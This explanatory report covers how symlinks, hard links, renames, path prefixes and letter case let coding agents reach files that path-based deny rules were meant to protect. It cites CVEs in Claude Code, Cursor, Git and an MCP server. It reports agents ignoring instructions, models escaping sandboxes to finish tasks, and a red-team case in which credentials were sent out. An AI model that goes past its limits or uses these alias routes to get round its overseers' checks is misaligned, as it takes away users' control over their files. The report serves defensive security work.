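# Symlinks, aliases and indirection as ways around path-based limits on AI agents

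## Files, paths and the limits placed on agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and edit a person's files, run commands and fetch web pages until it finishes the task or the person stops it. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor are widely used examples. People usually want to restrict what such an agent can access, and they tend to write rules that identify files, folders and sites by name, such as "do not read this file", "write only in this folder" or "fetch pages only from this site".

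A file, program or network service on a computer often has more than one name. A program that uses a second name, or alias, may reach something a rule was meant to protect without using the name in the rule. Operating systems had this problem long before language models existed, but agents have made it more pressing because they choose their own way through a task and run many commands that nobody reads closely.

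### How a computer names a file

The details below are those of Linux. macOS works in much the same way, and Windows has close equivalents.

A stored file is a sequence of bytes with a number that most users never see. A directory, or folder, is a list that pairs readable names with those numbers (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021, *Interlude*). If a holiday photo is file number 10, for example, the Photos folder holds an entry that connects "beach.jpg" to 10. The name is therefore part of the folder, separate from the file it leads to.

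Folders can hold other folders, forming a tree with a single root, written "/". A path is text that names a file by listing the folders that lead to it. An absolute path, such as /home/ana/photos/beach.jpg, starts at the root. A relative path starts from the working directory, the folder in which a running program currently operates. If Ana has opened a terminal in /home/ana, photos/beach.jpg leads to the same picture. From another folder, the same relative path may lead to a different picture or to none. Two dots in a path stand for the parent folder.

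Path resolution means finding the file or other object that a path refers to. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, Linux starts at the root or the working directory, looks up the first part of the path there, moves into the folder it finds, and repeats this with each part until the path ends. One of those parts may be a symbolic link, or symlink, which is a small file that redirects whoever opens it to another path. Linux resolves the path inside the link before continuing with the rest, and returns an error if one path involves more than 40 links. An office might keep a symlink called "latest" and change it each month to point to the folder with the newest accounts.

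The Linux man page *symlink(7)* describes a symlink as "a pointer to another name, and not to an underlying object". It can therefore lead to a folder, a file on another disk, or nothing if someone has deleted the target. Most operations follow the link to its target, but a few, such as deletion, act on the link itself.

A hard link is a second directory entry for the same stored file. If a recipe has one entry in the Soups folder and another in the Winter folder, a correction made through either entry appears in both. The Linux man-pages' *link(2)* states that it is impossible to tell afterwards which name came first. Unlike symlinks, hard links on Linux cannot point to folders or to files on another filesystem.

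The system can also replace what appears in a whole section of the tree by attaching another filesystem, or another part of the same one, at a folder called a mount point. For example, when someone plugs in a USB stick, its contents appear inside a folder on the laptop. While the stick is attached, that folder's path leads to the stick instead of to what was there before.

A process is a running program, and a child process is one that another process has started, as when a click in an email program opens the web browser. The child inherits its parent's working directory and a copy of the parent's environment variables. The Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes these variables as strings of the form name=value. One called LANG, for example, sets the language of a program's messages. Programmers often put passwords and access keys in environment variables, and commonly keep them in a project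 file named .env, which the project's programs load at startup. That file is the usual "secrets file" in the documentation of coding agents.

Operating systems have long had their own limits on file access. When a process asks to open a file, Linux compares the process's user and groups with the file's owner and group to decide whether the process may read, write or execute it. This keeps Ana's files from Ben if the two share a computer, but not from a program that Ana has started, such as an agent.

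### How an agent acts

The language model in a coding agent produces only text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request such as "read this path", "replace this passage", "run this command" or "fetch this address". A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can run to hundreds of these rounds, and that the harness works with the user's privileges throughout.

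The harness has more information about some tools' actions than about others'. It implements the built-in tools, so when the model calls one to read a file, the harness receives the exact path and can block the read. The shell tool passes a line of text to the system's command interpreter, which starts compilers, test runners or package managers as child processes. Those processes open whatever files they need without going through the harness. Agents rely heavily on the shell because the built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations.

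Plaskett (2026) points out in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a white paper from the security firm NCC Group, that the model chooses which tool calls to make, so the harness is responsible for stopping dangerous ones.

### One rule in three places

A limit can sit in the model's written instructions, in a check inside the harness, or in a sandbox. A sandbox is a restriction that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a process and any processes it starts. The rule "do not read the secrets file" takes a different form in each of these three places.

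| Where the rule sits | What the user writes | What enforces it | What the enforcer has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A sentence in the prompt or in a file of project notes | The model | That sentence, among all the other text of the session |
| Agent program | A "deny" entry for reading .env | The harness | The path in a tool call, or the text of a command, before anything runs |
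| Sandbox | A read block on .env in the sandbox settings | The operating system | Each attempt by a running process to open the file |

A written instruction is the easiest limit to add and the weakest. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, the project notes file, shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and found unfollowed instructions among the causes of 56. Sometimes the model acknowledged the instruction and went ahead anyway. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text when it condensed a long session, a problem that using a more obedient model would not fix.

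A rule in the agent program does not depend on the model's cooperation. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and acts on the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. A deny rule for .env is part of a denylist, which blocks only what it names, whereas an allowlist permits only what it names. The .env rule covers the built-in file tools, and when a requested path runs through a symlink, Claude Code also checks the link's target. In the shell, Claude Code recognizes common file-reading commands and checks the files they name, but Anthropic warns that the rule does not cover a script that opens the file itself. This gap is large in practice, as 77 of the 290 reports involved the shell getting around a policy on built-in tools.

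An "ask" rule prompts the user to approve or refuse an action. How well this check works depends on the user's attention. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew.

Developers added sandboxes partly to reduce the number of approval prompts. The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to the running process and its children, so the limits hold however the command looked before it ran. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundary, while an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. By default, Codex can edit files and run routine commands within the workspace, the project folder in which the agent is meant to work. Network access stays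 off unless the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

A sandbox does not by itself protect the secrets file. In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default. When on, it limits a command's writes to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but Anthropic cautions that commands can still read most of the computer, including credential files. The user therefore has to block reads of the secrets file explicitly. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so the built-in Read tool can still open a file that is blocked only in the sandbox settings. A deny rule in the permission settings is the better starting point, since Claude Code also applies those rules in the sandbox. If the secrets are also in environment variables, they need a separate entry, which removes the variables before each sandboxed command runs.

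Codex has a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example in which one entry denies every file whose name ends in .env but leaves the rest of the workspace writable. Unlike in Claude Code's permission rules, the more specific path takes precedence in a Codex profile, so a user can forbid a folder and reopen one part of it. Codex does not run a command if the platform cannot enforce the chosen profile. If the machine cannot support the sandbox, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has configured it to exit instead.

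Defaults vary just as much. Of the six products that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor turned a sandbox on by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left it to the user, and OpenCode had none. All three agents in Plaskett's review have a way to run a command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, for instance, the model may ask to retry a blocked command outside it. A setting turns this off, but where the retry remains available, the sandbox's protection depends on the approval step.

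Limits also differ in who can change them. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that nobody can re-allow a path once an administrator has denied it in the permission rules, but that users can widen what the sandbox lets commands read.

### Why an agent crosses a limit

An agent may open a forbidden file by mistake because it misunderstands the request, accesses more of the disk than the task needs, or uses a tool incorrectly. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder instead, because the command interpreter treats that character as shorthand for the home folder.

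In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a project file, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A rule in the model's instructions then competes with instructions that an adversary wrote to defeat it.

The remaining cause is that an agent treats a limit as an obstacle to its task and finds another way. This report calls this an unprompted workaround, meaning a route around a known limit that neither the user nor planted text asked the agent to look for. Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It expects that as models improve, they will make fewer plain errors and become more skilled at finding unexpected paths to a goal.

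It is hard to tell from public reports how often each cause operates. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of their 290 reports to a wrong action by the model and 21 to prompt injection, with some reports counted under more than one cause. Most of the reports come from issue trackers, where people write up damage they have noticed. A silent leak of credentials is easy to miss, so the figure for injection is probably too low. The classification has no separate category for unprompted workarounds, which could fall under several of the existing ones, so it doesn't show how common they are. Controlled tests are better suited to measuring that.

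The causes can also be hard to tell apart in a single case. In February 2026, a researcher on an internal security exercise at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the contents of a credentials file to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the hostile text arrived as the user's own request, defenses that judge an action by what the user wants had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this: a block on the outgoing connection and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

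## Why a rule about a name can miss the file

The rule "do not read .env" specifies one name, but the user wants to protect the file under all of its names. People write rules this way because, as Commey (2026) notes in *Names Are Not Objects*, names are what the model emits and what a human can read.

An action, however, affects the object that a name leads to, and two names can lead to the same object. *Naming and Binding of Objects* (Saltzer, 1978) treats this as the reason for having names. If one program calculates a stock price average and another keeps the prices current, both need to refer to a single shared list, because updates to one copy would not appear in a separate copy. It is therefore normal for one object on a computer to have several names.

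The object a name refers to can also change. A name has meaning only relative to a context, which Saltzer defines as a partial mapping from names to objects. A folder is one such context. If someone edits the folder after a user writes down a name but before a program uses it, the program may get a different object.

A rule about names protects a file only if it covers every name that leads to that file, in every state the system can get into.

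### The condition a denylist must meet

Let res(n, s) be the object that name n leads to when the system is in state s. The state includes everything that affects the lookup, such as the entries in each folder, the text inside each symlink, the mounted filesystems and the working directory. If n leads to nothing, res(n, s) has no value. Let P be the set of objects the user wants to protect, and D the set of names on a denylist. The denylist protects P only if:

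*for every name n and every reachable state s, if res(n, s) is in P, then n is in D.*

A reachable state is one the system can get into while the rule applies, whether the user, another program or the agent causes it. The condition fails if a single unlisted name leads to a protected object in even one reachable state.

An administrator can't tell from a denylist alone whether a file on it can be reached by another name. Brindle (2006) made this a main objection to path rules in the blog post *Security Anti-Pattern*. To find out which programs can read a password file, an administrator has to read the rules and also search the filesystem for other names that lead to the file, and those names can change during the search.

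The condition must be met, the check must run on every access, and the name must still resolve to the same object when the program uses it.

### One file with three names

Suppose a workspace holds a file with inode number 41 at /work/secret, and the user has put that path on a denylist. A symlink at /work/notes contains the path /work/secret, and /work/draft is a hard link to the same file.

The simplest check compares the text of the requested path with the text of the rule. It catches /work/secret and misses the other two.

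A better check resolves the path to its canonical form before comparing. It turns /work/notes into /work/secret, so it catches the symlink as well. It doesn't catch the hard link, /work/draft, because that path has no symlinks or relative parts to resolve and is already canonical. As etbe (2006), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, wrote in *Novell releases AppArmor*, a file with hard links has no single canonical name.

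The remaining option is to compare file identity. The check follows the requested name to the stored file and reads that file's number and filesystem. All three names lead to file 41, so the check catches them all.

| Name | Text matching | Canonical path | File identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| /work/secret (its own path) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| /work/notes (symlink) | Missed | Covered | Covered |
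| /work/draft (hard link) | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Names covered | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Protection tied to a file's identity instead of its name can also fail. Many editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. In *Re: Upstream first policy*, a message to the kernel developers' mailing list, Linux creator Linus Torvalds (2010) pointed out that any protection attached to the old file then stays with the backup.

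Suppose the user edits the secret and the editor saves it as file 52. Both /work/secret and the symlink now lead to file 52, while the hard link still leads to file 41, the old version. A check that recorded the number 41 when the user wrote the rule now blocks the old version and leaves the current one open under both of its names. If the check instead looked up the number behind /work/secret at each request, it would protect the new version but open the old one, which may contain passwords that still work. To protect both, the system has to extend the protection to the new file and keep it on the old one.

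### Why denylists fail open and allowlists fail closed

Everyone who writes access rules forgets some entries. The user has no reason to notice one missing from a denylist, because the program opens the file and keeps working. A missing allowlist entry causes an error, so the user usually finds the mistake the same day.

A denylist is harder to check than an allowlist. It is safe only if no name missing from the list leads to a protected object, and the number of such names is unlimited. With an allowlist, it is enough to check that the names on the list don't lead to a protected object, and there are far fewer of them.

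GitHub lets customers set a denylist of paths whose contents its Copilot assistant should ignore, but according to its documentation, these exclusions currently do not apply to symbolic links. By default, Copilot can therefore still read an excluded file through a symlink to it.

Crispin Cowan of Novell defended AppArmor, a Linux security module that confines a program to the paths in its profile, in the comments on LWN's *Kernel Summit 2006* (2006). He accepted that a file can have several paths but argued that this would be a problem only for a system that lists what a program cannot access. If a profile permits only certain paths, an extra name elsewhere for the same file gives the program no additional access.

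An allowlist blocks names outside the list, but a permitted name can still lead to a file that isn't permitted. Course slides from UT Austin on agent permissions give the example of an agent that may use anything under /repo, where exports/latest is a symlink to payroll data in a private folder. A check that only compares text lets the request through because the symlink's own path is inside /repo. The slides recommend resolving the path first and then testing whether the result is still inside /repo.

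Brindle, replying to Cowan in the same thread, described a different kind of failure. A profile for a name server granted access to every path, on the assumption that the server would first lock itself into one folder and treat it as the root. If that step failed, the profile covered the whole disk. Brindle called this a "fail open" mechanism. Other commenters answered that an administrator could write the folder's full path into the profile, so that a failed lock-in would not give the server access to anything else. The dispute was as much about a badly chosen context as about paths, since "/" meant a small folder if the lock-in worked and the entire machine if it failed.

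Nobody can list in advance every file a coding agent will need, so users typically allow the whole workspace and then forbid a few files inside it. Those exceptions form a denylist, so although the setup looks like a safe allowlist, an agent may still reach a forbidden file through a name that isn't on the list.

### Reference monitors and confused deputies

Computer security researchers studied where to put such a check more than fifty years ago. The US Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that a barrier around the machine was not enough. The hard case was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. A coding agent influenced by a prompt injection is in much the same position.

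Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of authorized references. The report shows the permissions as a matrix, with rows for subjects, such as users and programs, and columns for objects. The matrix does not include names. The mechanism that does the checking must resist tampering, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

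The report applied these requirements to a commercial Honeywell system of the time. The hardware restricted each user program to its own area of memory but suspended the restriction while the operating system was acting on that program's behalf, so the check did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

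Child processes bypass a path rule in an agent's harness, and comparing paths more accurately would not prevent this.

A reference monitor must still check each request against the right party's permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler that had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same folder, and one user gave the name of that file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

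Hardy then considers whether the compiler should have checked the name. It could not refuse every file in another folder, since users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also could not refuse its own folder, because some users might have legitimate access to it, and the folder had not been named when the programmers wrote that code. Refusing only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed and would have required a new version of the compiler whenever somebody added another sensitive file.

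This failure happened because the compiler was acting for both its owner and its user and could not indicate whose permission it was using. It involved no aliases, and comparing file identity would not have prevented it, because the compiler had permission to write to the billing file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the owner's and the user's permissions, but some applications soon needed more than two sets.

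Hardy preferred to solve this with a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, and knowing its name wouldn't help. Aliases stop mattering too, because the system doesn't base access decisions on names. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different.

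An agent that reads a stranger's web page while holding its user's permissions is a deputy of this kind, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes capabilities for agents for that reason. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained, and argued that capabilities had to be the foundation. That is hard to do for agents, because they run on laptops whose compilers, editors and package managers are all built to open files by path.

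### AppArmor against SELinux

Linux developers argued for more than four years about whether the kernel should include a security module that, like AppArmor, applies rules to paths. SELinux, which was already in the kernel, stores a label with each file and applies rules to the labels.

According to the developers' *AppArmor FAQ* (2007), AppArmor computes the path after the kernel has found the object, so it does not simply compare the text a program supplies. This puts it in the middle column of the three-name example, because it treats the symlink like the file's own path but judges the hard link separately. An SELinux label belongs to the stored file, so it applies under all three names.

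In an example from Brindle's post, a user's shell has permission only to read /etc/hosts, a system file, but can write to a hard link to that file in the user's home folder. Writing to the link changes the system file. At the 2006 kernel summit, the SELinux developer Stephen Smalley opposed AppArmor, arguing that anything based on pathnames is inherently nondeterministic.

One argument for path rules is that they are easier to maintain. AppArmor's website describes its profiles as text files that even non-experts can usually review with ease, whereas an administrator troubleshooting SELinux has to search audit logs for mismatched labels. A labeling system also can't enforce anything until the files have correct labels. The *AppArmor FAQ* objects that a project that translated path rules into SELinux policy required relabeling the entire filesystem after each policy change. AppArmor's path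 rules also apply to files that do not exist yet, which matters for agents because they create files constantly. A path rule that a user writes today covers a .env file created tomorrow.

Torvalds went further and argued that for some files, the path is what needs protecting. Programs that need account information open whatever file is currently at /etc/passwd. A program allowed to replace /etc/hosts should not be able to replace /etc/passwd, even though both are in the same folder. Labels can imitate such a rule, but Torvalds considered it more direct to state which process may overwrite which path.

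Supporters of labels disagreed that a path deserves this trust. Morris (2007), in *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, replied that a path is not a reliable guide to the security of the object it leads to, because an alias, a configuration error or malware may have put something unexpected there. Morris drew a comparison with locks in programming, which protect an object rather than the route to it. Cox (2010), in *Re: Upstream first policy*, challenged Torvalds's own example. The program that updates the password file writes the new version under a temporary name and then renames it. If an attacker tampers with the temporary file, a path-based system trusts the result because of its final name, but a label-based system can still reject it because the label stays with the object.

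Cox called the password file a special case, and Torvalds agreed that security attached to contents is generally the common one, so they disagreed less than the tone of their messages suggests. A secrets file is the common case, because its owner cares about the contents under any name. A settings file that programs load from a fixed path is closer to Torvalds's password file, because replacing the file at that path can do as much harm as editing it. Cox's point applies there too, because the owner needs to control both the path and the origin of whatever ends up there. Agent users often have both kinds of file in one workspace.

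In practice the two methods also overlap. Another reply in the 2007 thread, *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, noted that SELinux uses pathnames to relabel files that programs have created with the wrong label, and that IBM's z/OS kept labels and canonical paths in a single database.

Wagner (2007), in *Re: [AppArmor 39/45]*, considered the objection to paths weak. Wagner thought a stronger objection was that AppArmor did not yet control network connections or communication between processes, so an attacker who took over a program might get out that way. On this view, Anderson's requirement that the check always run was more urgent than the choice between names and labels. Wagner still thought files were the hardest part, and judged that if AppArmor's approach to them was acceptable, it was two-thirds of the way to being a very useful tool.

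Torvalds had already ruled path-based modules acceptable when Corbet (2008) reported on the dispute in *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security*. Corbet wrote that they appeared "secure enough" for a number of applications, even though two policies could apply to one file under two names. In 2010 Torvalds noted that Ubuntu already used AppArmor and wrote, "We'll merge it." Linux 2.6.36 included AppArmor that October, as Brown (2010) reported in *Linux 2.6.36 muscles up with AppArmor security*. The decision was based on usefulness and existing users, and it did not resolve the objection about hard links.

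### Whether agents change the problem

Commey argues that agents bring back the old gap between names and objects, and that attackers can steer agents into creating aliases. Brindle had already written in 2006 that if a file's permissions depend on its name, a program that can rename the file or add a hard link to it can in effect change those permissions. Developers at that year's kernel summit already had a remedy, controlling who may create links, and AppArmor attempted to do this.

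Agents weaken the assumption behind that remedy. Cowan argued that anyone who created an alias from a permitted folder to a password file must already have had the privileges to create something so powerful. This is reassuring when the restricted program is a web server with a narrow job and its own account, but a coding agent starts with its user's privileges. An administrator can forbid a web server to create links with little disruption. Building software, however, routinely involves renaming and linking files, so a blanket ban would stop much of the work people want from an agent.

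An agent that can create aliases adds to the states the file system can reach, and a denylist has to work in all of them. If nobody could add or move names, a user could search once for every existing name of a secret and list them all. When an agent can create names, the denylist must also cover any name it could create in any folder it can write to.

How easily a program can get around a rule about a name depends on how the rule is checked. A check on canonical paths still works against a new symlink, but not against a new hard link. Renaming is worse for path rules because the file no longer has the listed name, so neither text matching nor a canonical path check covers any of its names. A check on file identity still works after a rename, but it misses a copy, which is a new file with its own identifying number. A program has to read the original to copy it, so a limit that blocks every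 read of the original also prevents copying.

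## Relative paths, links and letter case

Path rules either keep an agent inside a folder or keep it away from particular files. Five kinds of name can defeat such rules even if nothing on the disk changes between checking the path and using it. In the table below, the agent may work in /work/app but may not read the secrets file .env in that folder.

| Name the agent uses | What a simple check compares | What the system opens | Repair |
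|---|---|---|---|
| A relative path that climbs out of /work/app | The start of the path, which is /work/app | A file in a folder above | Work out the relative parts before comparing |
| A path in a neighboring folder, /work/app-old | The first characters, which match /work/app | A file in the neighboring folder | Compare whole folder names |
| A symlink in /work/app | The link's own path | The link's target, anywhere on the disk | Resolve links, then compare canonical paths |
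| A hard link in /work/app | A path that is already canonical | A stored file that also has an entry elsewhere | Compare file identity, or prevent links to outside files |
| .ENV instead of .env | The exact letters, which differ | The secrets file, if the filesystem ignores letter case | Compare names by the filesystem's own rules |

Programmers had trouble with all of these long before coding agents existed, and web servers provide the best-known examples.

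### Path traversal in web servers

A web server turns part of each requested address into a path below a folder of public files. Each double dot in that path leads up one folder, so a request with enough of them can get out of the public folder and reach the root. Reilly (2021) writes in *Path Traversal Attacks* that web servers have had this problem since the beginning, and that even the simplest server now refuses the plain form of such a request. Reilly worked on Microsoft's IIS web server from 1997 to 2004.

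Attackers responded by writing the same path differently. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000), IIS refused an ordinary relative path that left the public folder but accepted one encoded in certain Unicode characters. The Nimda worm used a similar flaw in IIS 5. SANS, a security training organization, explains that the server validated the name before converting the encoded characters, so it checked one path and opened another. For administrators who could not install the patch, the CERT Coordination Center recommended tightening the file permissions of the account IIS ran under. The operating system would then block access to files that IIS failed to protect.

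The Apache web server had a traversal flaw two decades later. According to MITRE's *CVE-2021-41773*, an entry in the public CVE list of known flaws, the cause was a change to how version 2.4.49 normalized paths. Attackers were already exploiting it. Apache had a fix two days after receiving the report, but it was incomplete, and within a week Apache had to announce a related flaw. The attack worked only where an administrator had not kept the usual default of denying access to everything outside the permitted folders, so this allowlist protected many sites even though the path check had failed.

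MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of kinds of programming error. *CWE-22* defines path traversal as an error in which a program uses outside input to build a path meant to lead to a file under a restricted folder, without neutralizing the parts that can make the path resolve outside that folder. The definition includes absolute paths. For instance, a common Python function for joining a folder to a filename discards the folder if the "filename" is an absolute path.

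MITRE recommends decoding the input once, converting it to a canonical path, and only then validating it. It warns against relying on a filter that deletes dangerous sequences, because the characters left over can form a new one. A program can also avoid the problem by not accepting paths from users. For example, it can give each permitted file a number and refuse any other input. A coding agent can't work that way because it has to use the file names that programmers and their tools have already chosen.

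Path traversal remains common although the fix is well known. CISA and the FBI's May 2024 alert, *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software*, says MITRE called such flaws "unforgivable" in 2007, and counts 55 that attackers were known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks path traversal sixth. One likely reason is that programmers have to apply the fix everywhere a program turns outside text into a path, and an attacker needs only one place they missed.

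### Symlinks and archives

MITRE's *CWE-61* covers programs that open files without properly accounting for symlinks to targets outside their intended area. MITRE treats this as a compound of four weaknesses that must all be present: predictable names, a race condition, a name that leads to the wrong object, and badly assigned permissions. That description fits the traditional case, in which a privileged program writes a temporary file to a shared folder where another user has planted a link. It fits agents less well because a symlink may arrive in the workspace as part of the project, and an agent can follow it without anyone guessing a name or winning a race.

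A downloaded ZIP or tar archive stores a name with each file, and the extracting program writes the file under that name. In the attack known as Zip Slip, some of those names lead outside the destination folder, through either relative path components or links. MITRE's *CWE-59*, a broader entry covering all kinds of links, includes a container management product that checked where a link in an archive led but not whether the target was another link. A reliable check must follow the whole chain of links.

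Extraction flaws still turn up in current software. CIRCL's *CWE-61*, a list of 277 flaws filed under that entry, includes a September 2025 advisory about astral-tokio-tar, a library for handling tar archives. Versions 0.5.3 and earlier could extract files outside the intended folder.

Git, the program most developers use to track and share code, stores symlinks as part of a project, so cloning (downloading) someone else's repository can also put symlinks the user did not create into the workspace.

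### Letter case in Git

Windows and macOS normally ignore letter case in filenames, so "Notes" and "notes" lead to the same file. Linux normally treats them as different names. On Windows or macOS, a case-sensitive check may therefore allow a name that leads to a protected file or directory.

The most sensitive location for Git is the .git folder in each repository. It holds Git's settings and its hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically at certain points. The contents of a downloaded project must not end up there, because a planted hook would run on the user's computer. GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* (2014) reported a critical flaw in all versions of the official Git client on filesystems that ignore or normalize letter case. Alpine Linux's *git* records a further flaw, in 2021, that affected only users who had a filesystem that ignored case, support for symlinks and certain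 file filters configured.

CVE-2024-32002 again combined letter case and symlinks, this time in repositories with submodules (repositories nested inside the main one). Vumetric's *Critical Git vulnerability allows RCE when cloning repositories with submodules (CVE-2024-32002)* (2024) explains that Git could confuse a folder with a symlink whose name differed only in case, and so write files meant for the submodule into a .git folder. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-32002*, those files could include a hook that Git ran before the clone had finished, so the user had no chance to inspect it.

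The attack required a hostile repository. Git's developers released fixes on May 14, 2024, in version 2.45.1 and six older release lines. Turning off Git's symlink support also blocked the attack. Because the flaw depended on two kinds of alias together, testing each kind separately could have missed it.

GitHub classified the flaw as path traversal, while NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD, classified it as link following. Counts such as CIRCL's 277 are therefore only a rough guide to how common each error is.

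### Folder names that begin the same way

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Its reference filesystem server gives a model access to files in folders the user has allowed. According to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s MCP Server Vulnerability*, the server tested whether a requested path started with the path of an allowed folder. If the user had allowed /work/app, a request for a file in /work/app-old would pass, because its path also starts with /work/app.

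GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists release 2025.7.1 as the fix. The developers published it on July 1, 2025, after a report from Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate.

Claude Code had the same flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794*, dated August 4, 2025, attributes it to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". To exploit it, an attacker needed both a folder whose name began with the name of Claude Code's working directory and a way to get untrusted text into the model's context. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* gives 0.2.111 as the first fixed version. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared.

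In this error, the request uses the file's own path rather than an alias, and the check wrongly treats that path as inside the allowed folder. Converting the path to canonical form isn't enough to fix this, since the canonical path of a file in /work/app-old still starts with /work/app. The check has to compare the paths one folder name at a time, or at least require a separator after the name of the allowed folder.

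### Checks that fail to resolve a link

The fix of July 1, 2025 also closed a symlink flaw that Beber had reported in the MCP filesystem server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes access to unintended files through symlinks inside allowed folders. *CVE-2025-53109*, by the cloud security company Wiz, traces the flaw to the code that ran when the server tried to resolve a link and failed. That code let an attacker bypass the check completely.

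Cursor had a similar fault a year later. Before an agent wrote to a file, Cursor resolved the path to check that the file was inside the workspace. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* explains that if resolution failed, Cursor fell back to the original path and wrote without asking for approval. The original path of a symlink in the workspace is inside the workspace, so it passed the check. The operating system then followed the link and wrote to its target, which could be anywhere the user had permission to write. In the GhostApproval disclosure, the user at least saw a prompt, although it named the wrong file.

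The flaw also let a malicious agent escape Cursor's sandbox by overwriting the program that applied it, so that later commands would run unsandboxed. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization*, published on June 25, 2026, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no known exploitation. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-50549*, the same release fixed a separate flaw that let an agent leave the workspace by manipulating its working directory.

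A developer might add such a fallback because agents often create new files, and resolving the path of a file that doesn't exist yet may fail. If the check refused every path it could not resolve, the agent could not add a file to a project. But the fallback in Cursor failed open, allowing writes even when the check could not determine where they would go. A safer check resolves the folder that will contain the new file, confirms that this folder is in the workspace, and then refuses the write if the last part of the path is a link it can't follow.

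### Why Claude Code needed two symlink fixes

Claude Code's deny rules needed symlink fixes twice in about four months. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), dated October 3, 2025, states that Claude Code did not account for symlinks when it applied these rules, so it could open a denied file through any symlink to that file that it had access to. Version 1.0.120 fixed this, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025). SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59829* describes the fix as resolving symlinks before applying the deny rules, which is the standard remedy.

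NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (February 6, 2026) describes nearly the same problem. Claude Code had "failed to strictly enforce" deny rules from its settings file when it reached a file through a symlink. Anthropic patched this in version 2.1.7.

It is unclear from NVD's record what the October fix had missed. Part of Claude Code may still have applied the rules without resolving links, or a later change may have undone the repair. Claude Code may also have resolved the requested path but not the path in the rule. A rule whose path runs through a symlink would then not match the resolved path, even though both lead to the same file.

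Wiz's *CVE-2026-25724* lists all versions before 2.1.7 as affected. This is only weak evidence that the October fix was incomplete from the start, because advisories often give only the version that fixed a flaw and treat everything earlier as affected.

A program with several path checks needs the same repair in each of them, and the earlier advisories show that Claude Code had more than one. The flaw published in August 2025 was in the check that kept Claude Code inside the working directory. The October flaw was in the check for denied files, and it was still present in many versions released after Anthropic had fixed the first flaw.

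A program can also follow symlinks indirectly, by calling another program that follows them. MITRE notes in its CWE-61 entry that people rarely report such cases, but that they are probably fairly common. An agent's shell tool is one example, because a fix to the built-in file tools does not cover it.

Similar flaws often recur in older software too. Apache introduced its flaw by changing path handling that had worked, and its first fix was incomplete. Git had another flaw in 2025, after those of 2014, 2021 and 2024. The researcher who found it called it very similar to CVE-2024-32002 (dgl.cx, 2025). The 2025 flaw depended on control characters in filenames instead of letter case, so it did not affect Windows directly, while macOS was vulnerable to both. Each Git fix addressed one way that Git and the filesystem could interpret a name differently, but left others unfixed.

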